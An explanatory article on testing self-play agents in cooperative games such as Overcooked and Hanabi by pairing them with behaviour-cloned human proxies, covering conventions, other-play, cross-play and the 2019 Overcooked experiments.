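# Testing self-play agents with cloned human partners: what the pairing shows about coordination

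## Self-play, cloned human partners and the two games used to test them

In self-play, a computer agent learns a game by playing with copies of itself, and all the copies improve together. In cooperative games, an agent trained this way often scores very well with its own copy but badly with any other partner, including people. Researchers measure this problem by pairing the agent with a *human proxy*, a model that imitates recorded human play, and comparing that pair's score with the score the agent earns with its own copy.

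In the kitchen game Overcooked, two cooks can meet head-on in a ring-shaped corridor, where one has to give way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, saw self-play agents repeatedly walk into the human cook until the human moved. For any given part of the task, the agents had usually settled on going either clockwise or anticlockwise, while people had no fixed preference. Two copies of an agent with the same habit rarely meet head-on, so training gives them little practice at stepping aside. This example illustrates what the test looks for, though Carroll and colleagues offer their account as speculation from watching games.

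### Terms

An agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent has observed so far. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error, so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely. Overcooked and Hanabi, the two games described below, are *common-payoff games*, in which all players receive the same reward.

In a two-player game, $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the expected total reward when the first player follows policy $\pi^1$ and the second follows $\pi^2$. Self-play searches for the pair of policies that maximizes $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*: one agent controls both players during training and improves both strategies step by step. The *self-play score* is the expected reward of the finished pair.

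Usually more than one pair of policies scores well. Two cooks can both circle clockwise or both circle anticlockwise, just as a country's drivers can all keep left or all keep right. A *convention* is one of these ways of coordinating, and it works only if the partner follows it too.

A *best response* to a fixed partner policy $h$ is the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi, h)$. Because the partner doesn't change, a learning algorithm can treat it as part of the environment. If $h$ is slow or clumsy, the best response will make allowances that would be pointless with a perfect partner.

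*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. When a game has only a few possible actions, this is an ordinary classification task. The model receives a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each action. Training penalises it for giving a low probability to the action the person chose, and does not use the game's score.

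### The pairing test

Carroll and colleagues laid out the test in a form that later researchers adapted to other games. It runs as follows.

1. Record people playing the game with each other. Carroll and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They threw out games that ended early or went very badly, and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long.
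2. Divide the games at random into two sets.
3. Use behaviour cloning to fit one model to each set. The first model is the *training clone*, which an agent may practise with. The second is the human proxy, which no competing agent meets before the test.
4. Freeze the proxy, so that it learns nothing during the test.
5. Pair each agent with the proxy for many games and average the team's score. Carroll and colleagues played 100 games for each of five training runs of an agent.
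6. Compare the result with the agent's self-play score.

At least one of the agents under test trained by self-play. Most versions of the test also include a *clone-trained agent*, which learned by reinforcement learning to play well with the training clone. Carroll and colleagues call this agent PPO-BC, after the learning algorithm and behaviour cloning. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call it BCP, for "behavioral cloning play". It is also called BR-BC, for best response to behaviour cloning.

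The proxy reflects the researchers' choices as well as the data. For every kitchen, Carroll and colleagues fitted five candidate training clones and five candidate proxies, then picked one of each by hand, preferring a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone. They reasoned that an imitation usually plays a little worse than the person it imitates, so the better model should stand in for the person. Their models also sometimes froze, repeating one useless action such as walking into each other, so they added a rule that forces a random action after three or more steps in the same position.

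The two data sets have to be separate because of the clone-trained agent. Every clone has quirks that no person shares, and reinforcement learning will exploit any that raise the agent's score. If the same model were used for training and testing, a high score would show only that the agent had learned to play with that model. The split doesn't affect the score of a self-play agent, which trains without human data, but it keeps the comparison between the two agents fair.

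A random split gives only partial protection, though, because both halves come from the same group of players and the same method turns each half into a model. Carroll and colleagues accept that the training clone is probably closer to the proxy than to a real human, so the test probably overstates somewhat how well clone-trained agents would do with real humans.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, guard against a related danger, that the research community will slowly tune its agents to one public set of proxies. They collected 147,621 human games of Hanabi and published 3,079 of them. They keep the proxies on a server, where each registered entrant gets one run of 1,000 games. Access to the proxies is more restricted than access to the data, since 2,000 of the published games come from the same pool as the proxies' training games.

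Step 6 needs some care. Suppose an agent scores 200 points with its copy and 90 with the proxy. Some of the missing 110 points may be beyond any agent's reach, because the proxy is slow or makes mistakes. To find out how many, Carroll and colleagues trained a further agent directly with the proxy, breaking the separation on purpose. That agent's score is the *gold standard*, an estimate of what a best response to the proxy can earn. The gap then splits in two:

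$$\text{self-play} - \text{with proxy} = (\text{self-play} - \text{gold standard}) + (\text{gold standard} - \text{with proxy})$$

If the gold standard in this invented example is 150, then 50 of the lost points are due to the partner's limits and 60 to the agent's failure to play as well as possible with that partner. Those 60 points are the *shortfall against best response*, which is the part of the gap relevant to conventions. The shortfall is probably an underestimate, because the gold standard comes from a learning algorithm that may have missed the best policy. If a study reports only the raw gap, readers can't tell how much of it is due to the agent.

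### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Human partners, real or cloned, are hard to come by, and many researchers test agents without them. The usual substitute is *cross-play*, which pairs agents that trained separately and have never met. Take two separately trained pairs, $A$ and $B$. Their cross-play score is the average over the two ways of mixing them,

$$XP(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A^1, B^2) + J(B^1, A^2)\right],$$

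where the raised number marks the seat. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give this definition and read a large difference between average self-play and average cross-play scores as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from training.

Cross-play is the standard measure of *zero-shot coordination*, a term with a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, it means working with any new partner without practising together. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the term, give humans as an example of such a partner. In their narrower formal problem, several designers must agree on a learning rule that each will use to build an agent for games they do not yet know, and they cannot consult each other about strategy. The partner in the strict sense is therefore an agent trained separately by the same method, and both agents' policies are fixed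 before they meet.

Researchers usually run one program several times from different random starting points and treat the resulting agents as strangers, rather than recruiting independent designers. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this shortcut matters by varying the details of the program. They found practically the same cross-play score within one version (4.89) as between versions (4.85). This is reassuring, but they tested only one training method in one cooperative game, Yokai.

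*Ad hoc teamwork* is the older and wider problem. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, asked for an agent that can work with many types of unfamiliar teammates without a strategy agreed beforehand. A teammate may follow hand-written rules, run somebody else's learning algorithm, or be a person. Hu and colleagues add that research on ad hoc teamwork typically lets the agent learn about its teammates while they play. According to *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), the agent also cannot assume that its teammates share its reward, whereas zero-shot coordination assumes they do.

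Pairing an agent with a cloned human is a case of ad hoc teamwork, and Dizdarević and colleagues classify their own challenge that way. The clone learned from people, by a method unrelated to the agent's. So an agent could pass the strict zero-shot test, coordinating smoothly with every agent trained separately by its own method, and still fail with the clone.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked, a much simplified version of a commercial video game. Two cooks move on a small grid, and the only objects are onions, dishes and soups. At every time step, each cook moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it, for instance to pick up an onion or put one down on a counter. Three onions in a pot become a soup after 20 steps of cooking. A cook must then put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area,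 which earns both players 20 points. Onions and dishes never run out. An episode lasts 400 steps, so the score measures how many soups the pair serves in a fixed time.

The trained agents receive the complete state of the kitchen. The game is hard because they must coordinate with a partner, and Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that make this coordination hard in different ways.

| Kitchen | What it demands |
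|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Both cooks share a tight space and must keep out of each other's way. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup, so the pair does best by dividing the work to suit. |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks travel between opposite corners of a ring and need compatible directions. This is the kitchen with the corridor. |
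| Forced Coordination | Collisions cannot happen, but neither cook can serve a soup alone, so they need a joint plan. |
| Counter Circuit | The efficient method, which is easy to overlook, is to pass onions across the counter to the pot instead of carrying them round. |

Cramped Room and Coordination Ring mostly test movement from one step to the next, whereas Forced Coordination almost entirely tests strategy. A single average over the five layouts would hide this difference. The starting position can also affect the results, most of all in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the two cooks have different jobs, so Carroll and colleagues ran their simulations with the agent in each position and reported the results separately.

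### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who win or lose as a team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or tries to play one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and each discard returns one. If a played card is the next in its colour's stack, it stays there, and completing a stack also returns a token. If the card does not fit, the team loses it and one of its three lives. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or one round after somebody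 draws the last card. The team scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25.

Hints are scarce, so players have to rely on conventions. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints per game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. A hint therefore has to convey more than its literal content. When a teammate points to a single red card early in the game, even a beginner tends to infer that the card must be playable, since the teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it.

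Agents that train by self-play develop their own codes without such reasoning. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used a colour hint to mean that the teammate's fourth card was probably safe to discard, and another that used the choice of colour to show which card to play. Both codes work if the partner knows them. In the two-player game, the ten best separately trained agents of this type each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but they scored far lower when paired with one another, in some cases almost zero.

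Part of that collapse comes from the scoring. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life gets zero, however many cards it has played. Much of the research before 2019 still counted those cards, so a pair that placed 15 correctly before its third mistake would have scored 15. Bard and colleagues expected the choice of rule to matter little in self-play, where partners do not misread each other, but found that it mattered considerably for teams of strangers. Scores under the two rules are not comparable. Under the strict rule, an average of 12 can come from a pair that scores about 12 in every game or from one that plays almost perfectly in half its games and scores zero in the rest. Dizdarević and colleagues report the median as well as the mean, which helps distinguish these cases.

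## Why an agent trained with copies of itself can fail with anyone else

Self-play has produced agents that play chess, Go and poker better than any human, in some cases without any human data. These agents beat people even though people make moves that the agents' copies never made. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because the games are competitive. An opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent, whereas a partner's mistake hurts both players.

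### Mistakes by opponents and by partners

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the point with two small games. In each, the agent moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and the two moves together determine the reward.

In the competitive game, the agent's gain is the human's loss, so the agent plans for the most damaging reply. It goes right, where that reply would leave it with 3 points. If the human picks the other move by mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so the agent plans for the most helpful reply. It goes left, where that reply would earn them 8 points each. If the human picks the other move by mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

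In both games, the agent wrongly assumes that the human will play perfectly. In a kitchen version of the cooperative game, the human is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best plan is for the human to fetch the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human looks ready to pick up a dish. An agent that expects perfect play will also go for a dish, so nobody will bring the onion.

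### What the minimax guarantee covers

A *zero-sum* game is one in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let $u(\pi, h)$ be the agent's expected reward when it follows policy $\pi$ against an opponent who follows $h$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that every finite two-player game of this kind has a value $v$, and that some policy $\pi^*$ earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent:

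$$\min_h u(\pi^*, h) = \max_\pi \min_h u(\pi, h) = v.$$

According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), this means the agent will not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does.

The guarantee covers opponents the agent has never met, including careless ones. However, the agent may not win by as much as possible against a weak player, and the guarantee holds only if training has found such a policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play can cycle between strategies without settling on one in games with hidden information, such as poker.

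Shared rewards reverse the guarantee. When an agent and its copy are at a *Nash equilibrium*, neither can gain by changing policy alone. In a zero-sum game, the copy is already doing as much damage as it can, so replacing it with a different opponent leaves the agent with the same reward or more. In a common-payoff game, the copy is already helping as much as it can, so replacing it with a different partner leaves the team with the same reward or less.

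*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game with two actions, $a$ and $b$, in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. Suppose one agent learned to play $a$ with its copy and another learned to play $b$ with its own. Each was optimal in training, but together they score 0. The paper defines *vulnerability* as the training score minus the score with the worst partner from a chosen set. In this example, each agent's vulnerability is 1, which is the entire reward. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of 0.

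A cautious agent could plan for the worst partner in this game too. It would choose $a$ or $b$ with equal probability and average 0.5 with any partner, half of what two players with a shared habit get. With ten equally good options, the same strategy would average only 0.1.

Self-play can still improve an agent's results with people, even without a guarantee. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained language models on a filtered selection of their own games of Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game that researchers can make cooperative, competitive or anything in between. The models' self-play scores rose 14- to 17-fold, and with human players they scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as the untrained models. The models already shared a large convention with people, the English language, which probably helped. According to the Diplomacy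 paper, an agent trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not end up using English.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a single choice. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9, but only if both players pull the same lever. The nine better levers have no labels to distinguish them.

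Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that the two players pull lever $i$, with lever 0 as the one that pays 0.9. The expected score is

$$J(p, q) = 0.9\,p_0 q_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_i q_i.$$

Self-play controls both $p$ and $q$, so it can reach the maximum score of 1.0 by having both players choose the same one of the nine better levers. All nine give the same score, so each training run settles on one by chance. When agents from two separate runs are paired, they match with probability $1/9$, so their expected score is about 0.11.

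The score of 0.11 is an average across pairs. Each pair gets 1.0 if its two agents happen to choose the same lever and 0 otherwise, so an average over a few training runs can mislead. Wolski and colleagues saw a milder form of this in the game Yokai, where cross-play scores clustered around several values, so they trained eight agents per version of their program.

An optimal self-play agent will never choose the 0.9 lever, because its reward is a tenth below the maximum. But it is the only lever that two strangers can both single out from the payoffs.

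### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, changes what the agent practises for. During training, the agent plays with a copy whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled. If the agent has learned to pull lever 4, its relabelled copy may pull lever 7 or lever 2. The training objective is the average score over all such relabellings $\phi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

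A short calculation shows where this leads. Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise pull one of the better levers. Relabelling spreads the partner's remaining choices evenly over the nine, so the objective becomes

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

This equals 0.11 at $p = 0$ and about 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, and it reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $p = 1$. Hu and colleagues ran both methods from 30 random starting points. The other-play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs, while the self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

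| Pair | Levers pulled | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent and its own copy | The same 1.0 lever | 1.0 |
| Two self-play agents from separate runs | Each a 1.0 lever settled by chance | 0.11 |
| Two other-play agents from separate runs | Both the 0.9 lever | 0.9 |
| Self-play agent and other-play agent | A 1.0 lever and the 0.9 lever | 0 |

Other-play requires the designer to supply the game's *symmetries*, meaning every way of renaming situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the ways of shuffling the five colours. They leave open how a program might discover symmetries for itself.

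In Hanabi, agents trained by an ordinary self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but 2.52 with other agents trained the same way. Adding other-play, which shuffles the colours during training, raised the average with other agents to 15.32 and left the average with copies almost unchanged at 23.93. But one agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play could not discourage this convention because it works however the colours are shuffled.

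Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that agents trained with other-play can still fail to coordinate with each other. In their two-round game, each player chooses between two levers, and a round pays 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Other-play agents choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each plan earns 0.5 on average when both agents follow it, and both plans are optimal under other-play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after a first-round match, and their average falls to −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties between equally good plans may explain part of the gap of more than eight points that remained in Hanabi.

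Human partners add another difficulty, because people do use labels. If the levers stood in a row, many people might pull the one on the far left. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such cues, so their solution suits a partner who reasons from the payoffs alone.

### How copies adapt to each other

The lever game illustrates *co-adaptation*, the process by which two players change in response to each other until they fit together. During training, a lever's value to either player is its payoff multiplied by the chance that the other player pulls it. Suppose random initial settings make both copies pull lever 4 with probability 0.12 and every other lever with probability just under 0.10. Lever 4 is then worth 0.12, slightly more than any other, so the update makes both copies pull it more often. That raises its value again, and the process continues until they pull nothing else. Pulling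 lever 4 was reinforced only because the other copy also tended to pull it, and from a different starting point the same program could have settled on lever 7.

Longer games also have the problem seen in the ring-shaped corridor, where copies that settle into a routine get little practice at anything else. A new partner soon leads the agent into unfamiliar situations. In one kitchen, for example, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents wait at the pot they always used while the human filled the other one.

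Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that recalculated the best joint plan after every move, so it had a plan for any situation. It also scored much worse with the proxy than with itself, apparently because it planned for a partner who moved as efficiently as possible.

Training made the copies compatible because, if one changed its route, the next updates could adjust the other to suit. Neither the finished agent nor the frozen proxy adjusts during the test, so they can keep clashing until the game ends. A person might learn to step aside after a few collisions, so a low score with a proxy can exaggerate the trouble that people would have with the same agent.

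MacQueen and Wright point to another way compatibility can depend on learning together. Players who keep reacting to one another's past actions can become correlated, much as drivers do when they obey the same traffic light. Suppose two learners in the game with actions $a$ and $b$ matched every time during training, both playing $a$ for half of it and $b$ for the other half. A policy built from one learner's overall frequencies would choose $a$ and $b$ equally often, so it would match a new partner only half the time.

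### Splitting the gap

Write $SP$ for the self-play agent, $H$ for the human proxy and $BR(H)$ for a best response to that proxy. The two parts of the gap then follow from adding and subtracting $J(BR(H), H)$:

$$J(SP,SP) - J(SP,H) = \underbrace{\left[J(SP,SP) - J(BR(H),H)\right]}_{\text{partner's limits}} + \underbrace{\left[J(BR(H),H) - J(SP,H)\right]}_{\text{shortfall against best response}}$$

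The equation is simple arithmetic based on Carroll and colleagues' gold-standard comparison, which they used to argue that human error alone could not explain the self-play agents' low scores with the proxy.

Suppose a proxy in the lever game pulls the leftmost 1.0 lever 60% of the time and the 0.9 lever 40% of the time. The best response is to always pull the leftmost 1.0 lever, which earns 0.6 on average. A self-play agent that settled on a different 1.0 lever scores 0. Its gap of 1.0 is made up of 0.4 that no agent could avoid, because this proxy can't be predicted perfectly, and a shortfall of 0.6. A self-play agent that happened to settle on the leftmost 1.0 lever has no shortfall. An other-play agent earns 0.36 with this proxy, so its shortfall is 0.24.

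The true shortfall can't be negative, because no policy does better with $H$ than a best response. The term for the partner's limits can be negative, but only if self-play gets stuck on a pair of policies that is worse than the best possible pair. A team that includes the proxy can then outscore the self-play pair. Carroll and colleagues found this in one seating of the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where an agent and the proxy outscored two self-play agents. They suggest that reinforcement learning had trouble learning the role that the human model filled. In such a case "partner's limits" is a poor name for the term, since the proxy contributed something that the agent's copy lacked.

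The term for the partner's limits can also include losses from conventions. If the proxy always pulled the 0.9 lever, the agent's best response would be to pull it too, and the term would include the 0.1 lost to the proxy's habit.

The gold standard is a trained agent and may score lower than $BR(H)$. Each point it loses lowers the measured shortfall by one point and raises the measured effect of the partner's limits by one point, so the total stays the same. A badly trained gold standard could make the measured shortfall negative.

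### Arbitrary and inefficient conventions

An arbitrary convention can be perfectly efficient. Pulling lever 4 earns the maximum as long as both players do it, and the self-play agents in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment scored within about a point of perfect when playing with their own copies. Although each agent's code worked with its copies, one used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another read the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

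Players who share an *inefficient* convention get less reward than they could. If both pull the 0.9 lever, neither can gain by switching alone, because mismatched choices get no reward. The pair is therefore in equilibrium, even though each round gives it 0.1 less than the best available reward. Hu and colleagues note that self-play can end up in inefficient equilibria, and that a lot of earlier research tried to steer it towards better ones.

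The most efficient strategy for agents trained together can fail with a new partner. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right, or by slowing down. Robots trained by self-play settle on a side at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time. Slowing down wastes time at every meeting, but it doesn't require both robots to have learned the same side.

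A low score with a proxy can show that the agent learned an arbitrary convention the proxy doesn't share, provided that the gold standard is clearly higher. It can't show that the convention is inefficient, because an excellent self-play agent and a mediocre one can both fail with the same partner. An inefficient convention can also go undetected when the proxy shares it. If the agent and the proxy both pull the 0.9 lever, for example, there is no shortfall. To detect inefficiency, researchers have to compare the self-play score with a better score that another team has achieved in the same game.

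Even a large shortfall doesn't prove that a convention is to blame, since lack of practice in unfamiliar situations lowers the same score. It also doesn't identify the convention, a criticism Fukushima and Puphal (2026) make of tests that swap partners in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. They examine individual moves in Hanabi instead. They calculate the exact chance that a card will fail if played, given the hints the player has received and the cards in view, and compare it with how often such plays do fail. Some of their agents were trained with off-belief learning, which controls how much an agent reads into its partner's actions. In the version that reads the most into them, cards played immediately after a colour hint should have failed 41.1% of the time based on the literal information, but they failed 0.8% of the time, so the hint most likely served as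 a signal to play the card. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked that response for both players, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later.

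## The 2019 Overcooked experiment that paired self-play agents with cloned humans

Carroll and colleagues ran the pairing test separately in each of their five kitchens, with new clones and agents for each one. They expected agents that train only with one another to do badly with the human proxy, and they expected practice with even a crude model of a person to recover much of the lost performance. The simulations supported both predictions. The paper shows the scores in bar charts without printing the values, so readers can rank the agents from its text but will find almost no exact scores there.

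### The recordings and the clones

The researchers discarded any game in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone, so the clones never learned from the weakest human teams. The cut-off ranged from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. After this filtering, Forced Coordination had 12 games and the other four kitchens had 15 to 17 each. Each game yielded two records, one per player, for a total of about 36,000 time steps per kitchen. For each model, the researchers set aside 15% of the data to check the fit.

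To help the models generalize from so few games, Carroll and colleagues replaced the map of the kitchen with a hand-designed set of 64 numbers. Most of these give the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook, the serving area, and the nearest onion, dish, soup and dispensers. Pots get a separate entry for each condition, from empty to ready. The rest record the player's location, the direction the player is facing and whether there is an empty counter alongside. A clone that has learned to walk to a dish two squares to its left can therefore do so anywhere in the kitchen. But it receives no information about a second dish further off, or about what its partner did a moment ago. The reinforcement-learning agents received the whole map.

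The network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers had also tried a more elaborate imitation method, in which one network learns to distinguish human play from imitated play while another learns to produce play that the first classifies as human. In early trials, this method produced worse models of human play than plain behaviour cloning.

When paired with copies of themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so they are weaker stand-ins for people in those two kitchens. The order of play may also have affected the comparison between kitchens. A conference reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper pointed out that if everyone played the kitchens in the same order, people would have had more practice by the later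 ones.

The rule that frees a stuck clone with a random move makes the proxy less likely to freeze but also less predictable. Carroll and colleagues saw no other effect on the models' behaviour. However, *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the recorded human actions are "do nothing".

The error bars in the paper reflect five training runs of the agent. Because each kitchen has a single proxy, chosen by hand, they don't cover the differences that another proxy fitted to the same games might have made.

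Researchers still use these recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a split of 70% for training and 30% for testing, which leaves just three games for the Forced Coordination proxy.

### The agents

The *self-play agent* learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. An untrained agent that moves at random will almost never complete a soup, so Carroll and colleagues added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot. They reduced these rewards to zero over the course of training.

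*Population-based training* (PBT) used three agents instead of one. In each round, every pair practised together, and one partner learned while the other stayed fixed. The researchers then replaced the weakest agent with a copy of the best one and randomly altered some of the copy's training settings, such as its learning rate. They thought agents that had trained with several partners might cope better with a human.

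The *joint planner*, the program that recalculates its plan after every move, used search instead of learning. It looked for the best plan for both cooks together, up to three deliveries ahead. The search took too much computation to run in all five kitchens, so Carroll and colleagues ran it in two.

The researchers also entered the training clone as an agent, so that one imitation of a person played with another. A reviewer called this an inappropriate baseline because the aim is to collaborate with a human, not to act like one. That is a fair point about the aim, but the clone is a useful comparison because it was never trained to earn reward. Any agent that scores below it with the proxy has gained nothing from its skill at the game.

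The *clone-trained agent* learned using PPO with the training clone as its partner. Agents that were paired with a competent clone from the start often failed to learn the game. They left the clone to make the soups alone and did not improve.

The shared reward helps explain this. An agent that does nothing useful still receives the reward for the clone's work. If its first clumsy attempts at cooking get in the clone's way, the score falls, and training will favour staying out of the way. The agent would have to score lower for a while before it could improve.

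Carroll and colleagues started with self-play, in which both cooks are beginners, so the agent had to learn to cook instead of relying on a competent partner. They then gradually replaced the agent's copy with the clone until the agent trained only with the clone. In Cramped Room, for example, training was pure self-play for the first 500,000 time steps, and the share of self-play then fell steadily to zero at 3 million. They skipped the self-play phase only in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, so an idle agent earns nothing.

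In four of the five kitchens, the clone-trained agent had first trained through self-play, so the experiment compares self-play alone with self-play followed by practice with a clone.

The *gold standard* was trained the same way as the clone-trained agent, but with the proxy in place of the training clone. Carroll and colleagues attribute the difference between the two agents' scores to the differences between the training clone and the proxy.

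### Scores with the proxy

The self-play and PBT agents did very well with their own partners and far worse with the proxy. They struggled even to match the clone. The clone-trained agent did much better than either and came closer to the gold standard, while the clone usually landed between the clone-trained agent and the self-play agents. From best to worst, the general order was:

1. two self-play agents together
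2. the gold standard with the proxy
3. the clone-trained agent with the proxy
4. the clone with the proxy
5. the self-play or PBT agent with the proxy

This order of scores divides the gap into two parts. The drop from the self-play pair to the gold standard is due to the partner's limits, and the further drop to the self-play agent with the proxy is the agent's shortfall against best response. Carroll and colleagues describe a large gap between the clone and the gold standard. The self-play agent scored no better than the clone, so its shortfall must have been large too.

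The order did not hold in Asymmetric Advantages, where a team with the proxy beat the self-play pair in one starting position. Reinforcement learning also had trouble in the other position, where the trained agent left most of the hard work to the human model. The gold standard used the same learning algorithm, so the measured shortfall in this kitchen may be much smaller than the true one.

The best available numbers come from *Cooperative AI for Overcooked*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Nestorov (2023) repeated the experiment in two kitchens, with the original training settings and four training runs per agent. The scores are for games with the proxy and are new measurements, not the values behind the 2019 charts.

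| Agent playing with the proxy | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68 | 57 |
| PBT | 65 | 70 |
| Clone | 127 | 59 |
| Clone-trained | 119 | 143 |

The main result held, with the clone-trained agent beating both the self-play and the PBT agent by about 50 points in Asymmetric Advantages and by more than 70 in Coordination Ring. The rest of the ranking varied more between layouts than Nestorov suggests in the thesis, which lists the order from lowest to highest as self-play, PBT, the clone and the clone-trained agent. In Asymmetric Advantages, PBT scored slightly below self-play, and the clone scored highest of all. In Coordination Ring, the clone scored below PBT and barely above self-play.

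The thesis gives no number for the gold standard, but the table puts a lower limit on the shortfall. A best response to the proxy must earn at least as much as any agent in the table, apart from sampling error. That means at least 127 points in Asymmetric Advantages and 143 in Coordination Ring.

With their own partners, the PBT agents scored 180 in Asymmetric Advantages and 170 in Coordination Ring. With the proxy, they scored 115 and 100 points less. Another agent could have earned at least 62 of those 115 points and 73 of those 100 with the proxy. So in this rerun, the proxy's limits account for less than half of the loss in Asymmetric Advantages and about a quarter at most in Coordination Ring.

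Carroll and colleagues suggest that the ranking arises because an agent trained with its own copy in effect uses that copy as its model of the partner, and the copy is a poor model of a person. They checked this by using each agent to predict people's moves. The self-play and PBT agents predicted badly, while the clones did reasonably well. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) confirms the self-play result in three Overcooked kitchens, where a self-play model predicted human moves no better than random guessing. Carroll and colleagues also tested their agents with 60 people and found the same trend, though it was weaker.

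### The planning experiment

The joint planner scored higher with its own copy than the self-play agents did with theirs. With the proxy, its score fell far below that of the planning gold standard, a second planner that could look up exactly what the proxy would do in any situation. Both planners were strong players, but the joint planner did worse because it planned for an ideal partner instead of the proxy.

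Carroll and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to the proxy's slower pace. A plan that depends on the partner reaching the pot in four steps will go wrong if the partner takes ten. Replanning after every move doesn't solve the problem, because each new plan still assumes that the partner will move quickly from then on.

A third planner, the counterpart of the clone-trained agent, used the training clone as its model of the partner. It failed badly. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made each human model always take its most probable action. The planner and the proxy often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

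A small error in the model could cause this. Suppose the planner waits for its partner to step aside, as the training clone would, but the proxy stands still. Nothing in the kitchen has changed, so the planner makes the same plan and waits again, and the proxy again stands still. If either acted with some randomness, one of them would eventually make a different move.

The clone-trained agent benefited from a clone that was only roughly accurate, while the planner needed the exact proxy, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the paper. The cause may be the lack of randomness in the planner's case more than planning itself. The learning agent's practice clone sampled its actions according to their probabilities, so the agent saw it react in several ways to the same situation.

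The planning scores are also rougher than the others because each game lasted 100 time steps instead of 400, and the researchers multiplied the result by four. All the players in this experiment acted without randomness, including the proxy when it played with the joint planner, so loops could have added to that planner's losses too.

### Habits the researchers observed

Carroll and colleagues present all their observations of play as speculation. They did not count how often each habit occurred or measure how much it lowered the score.

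In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents always waited at the top pot. People and the clone-trained agent used both pots, depending on the situation.

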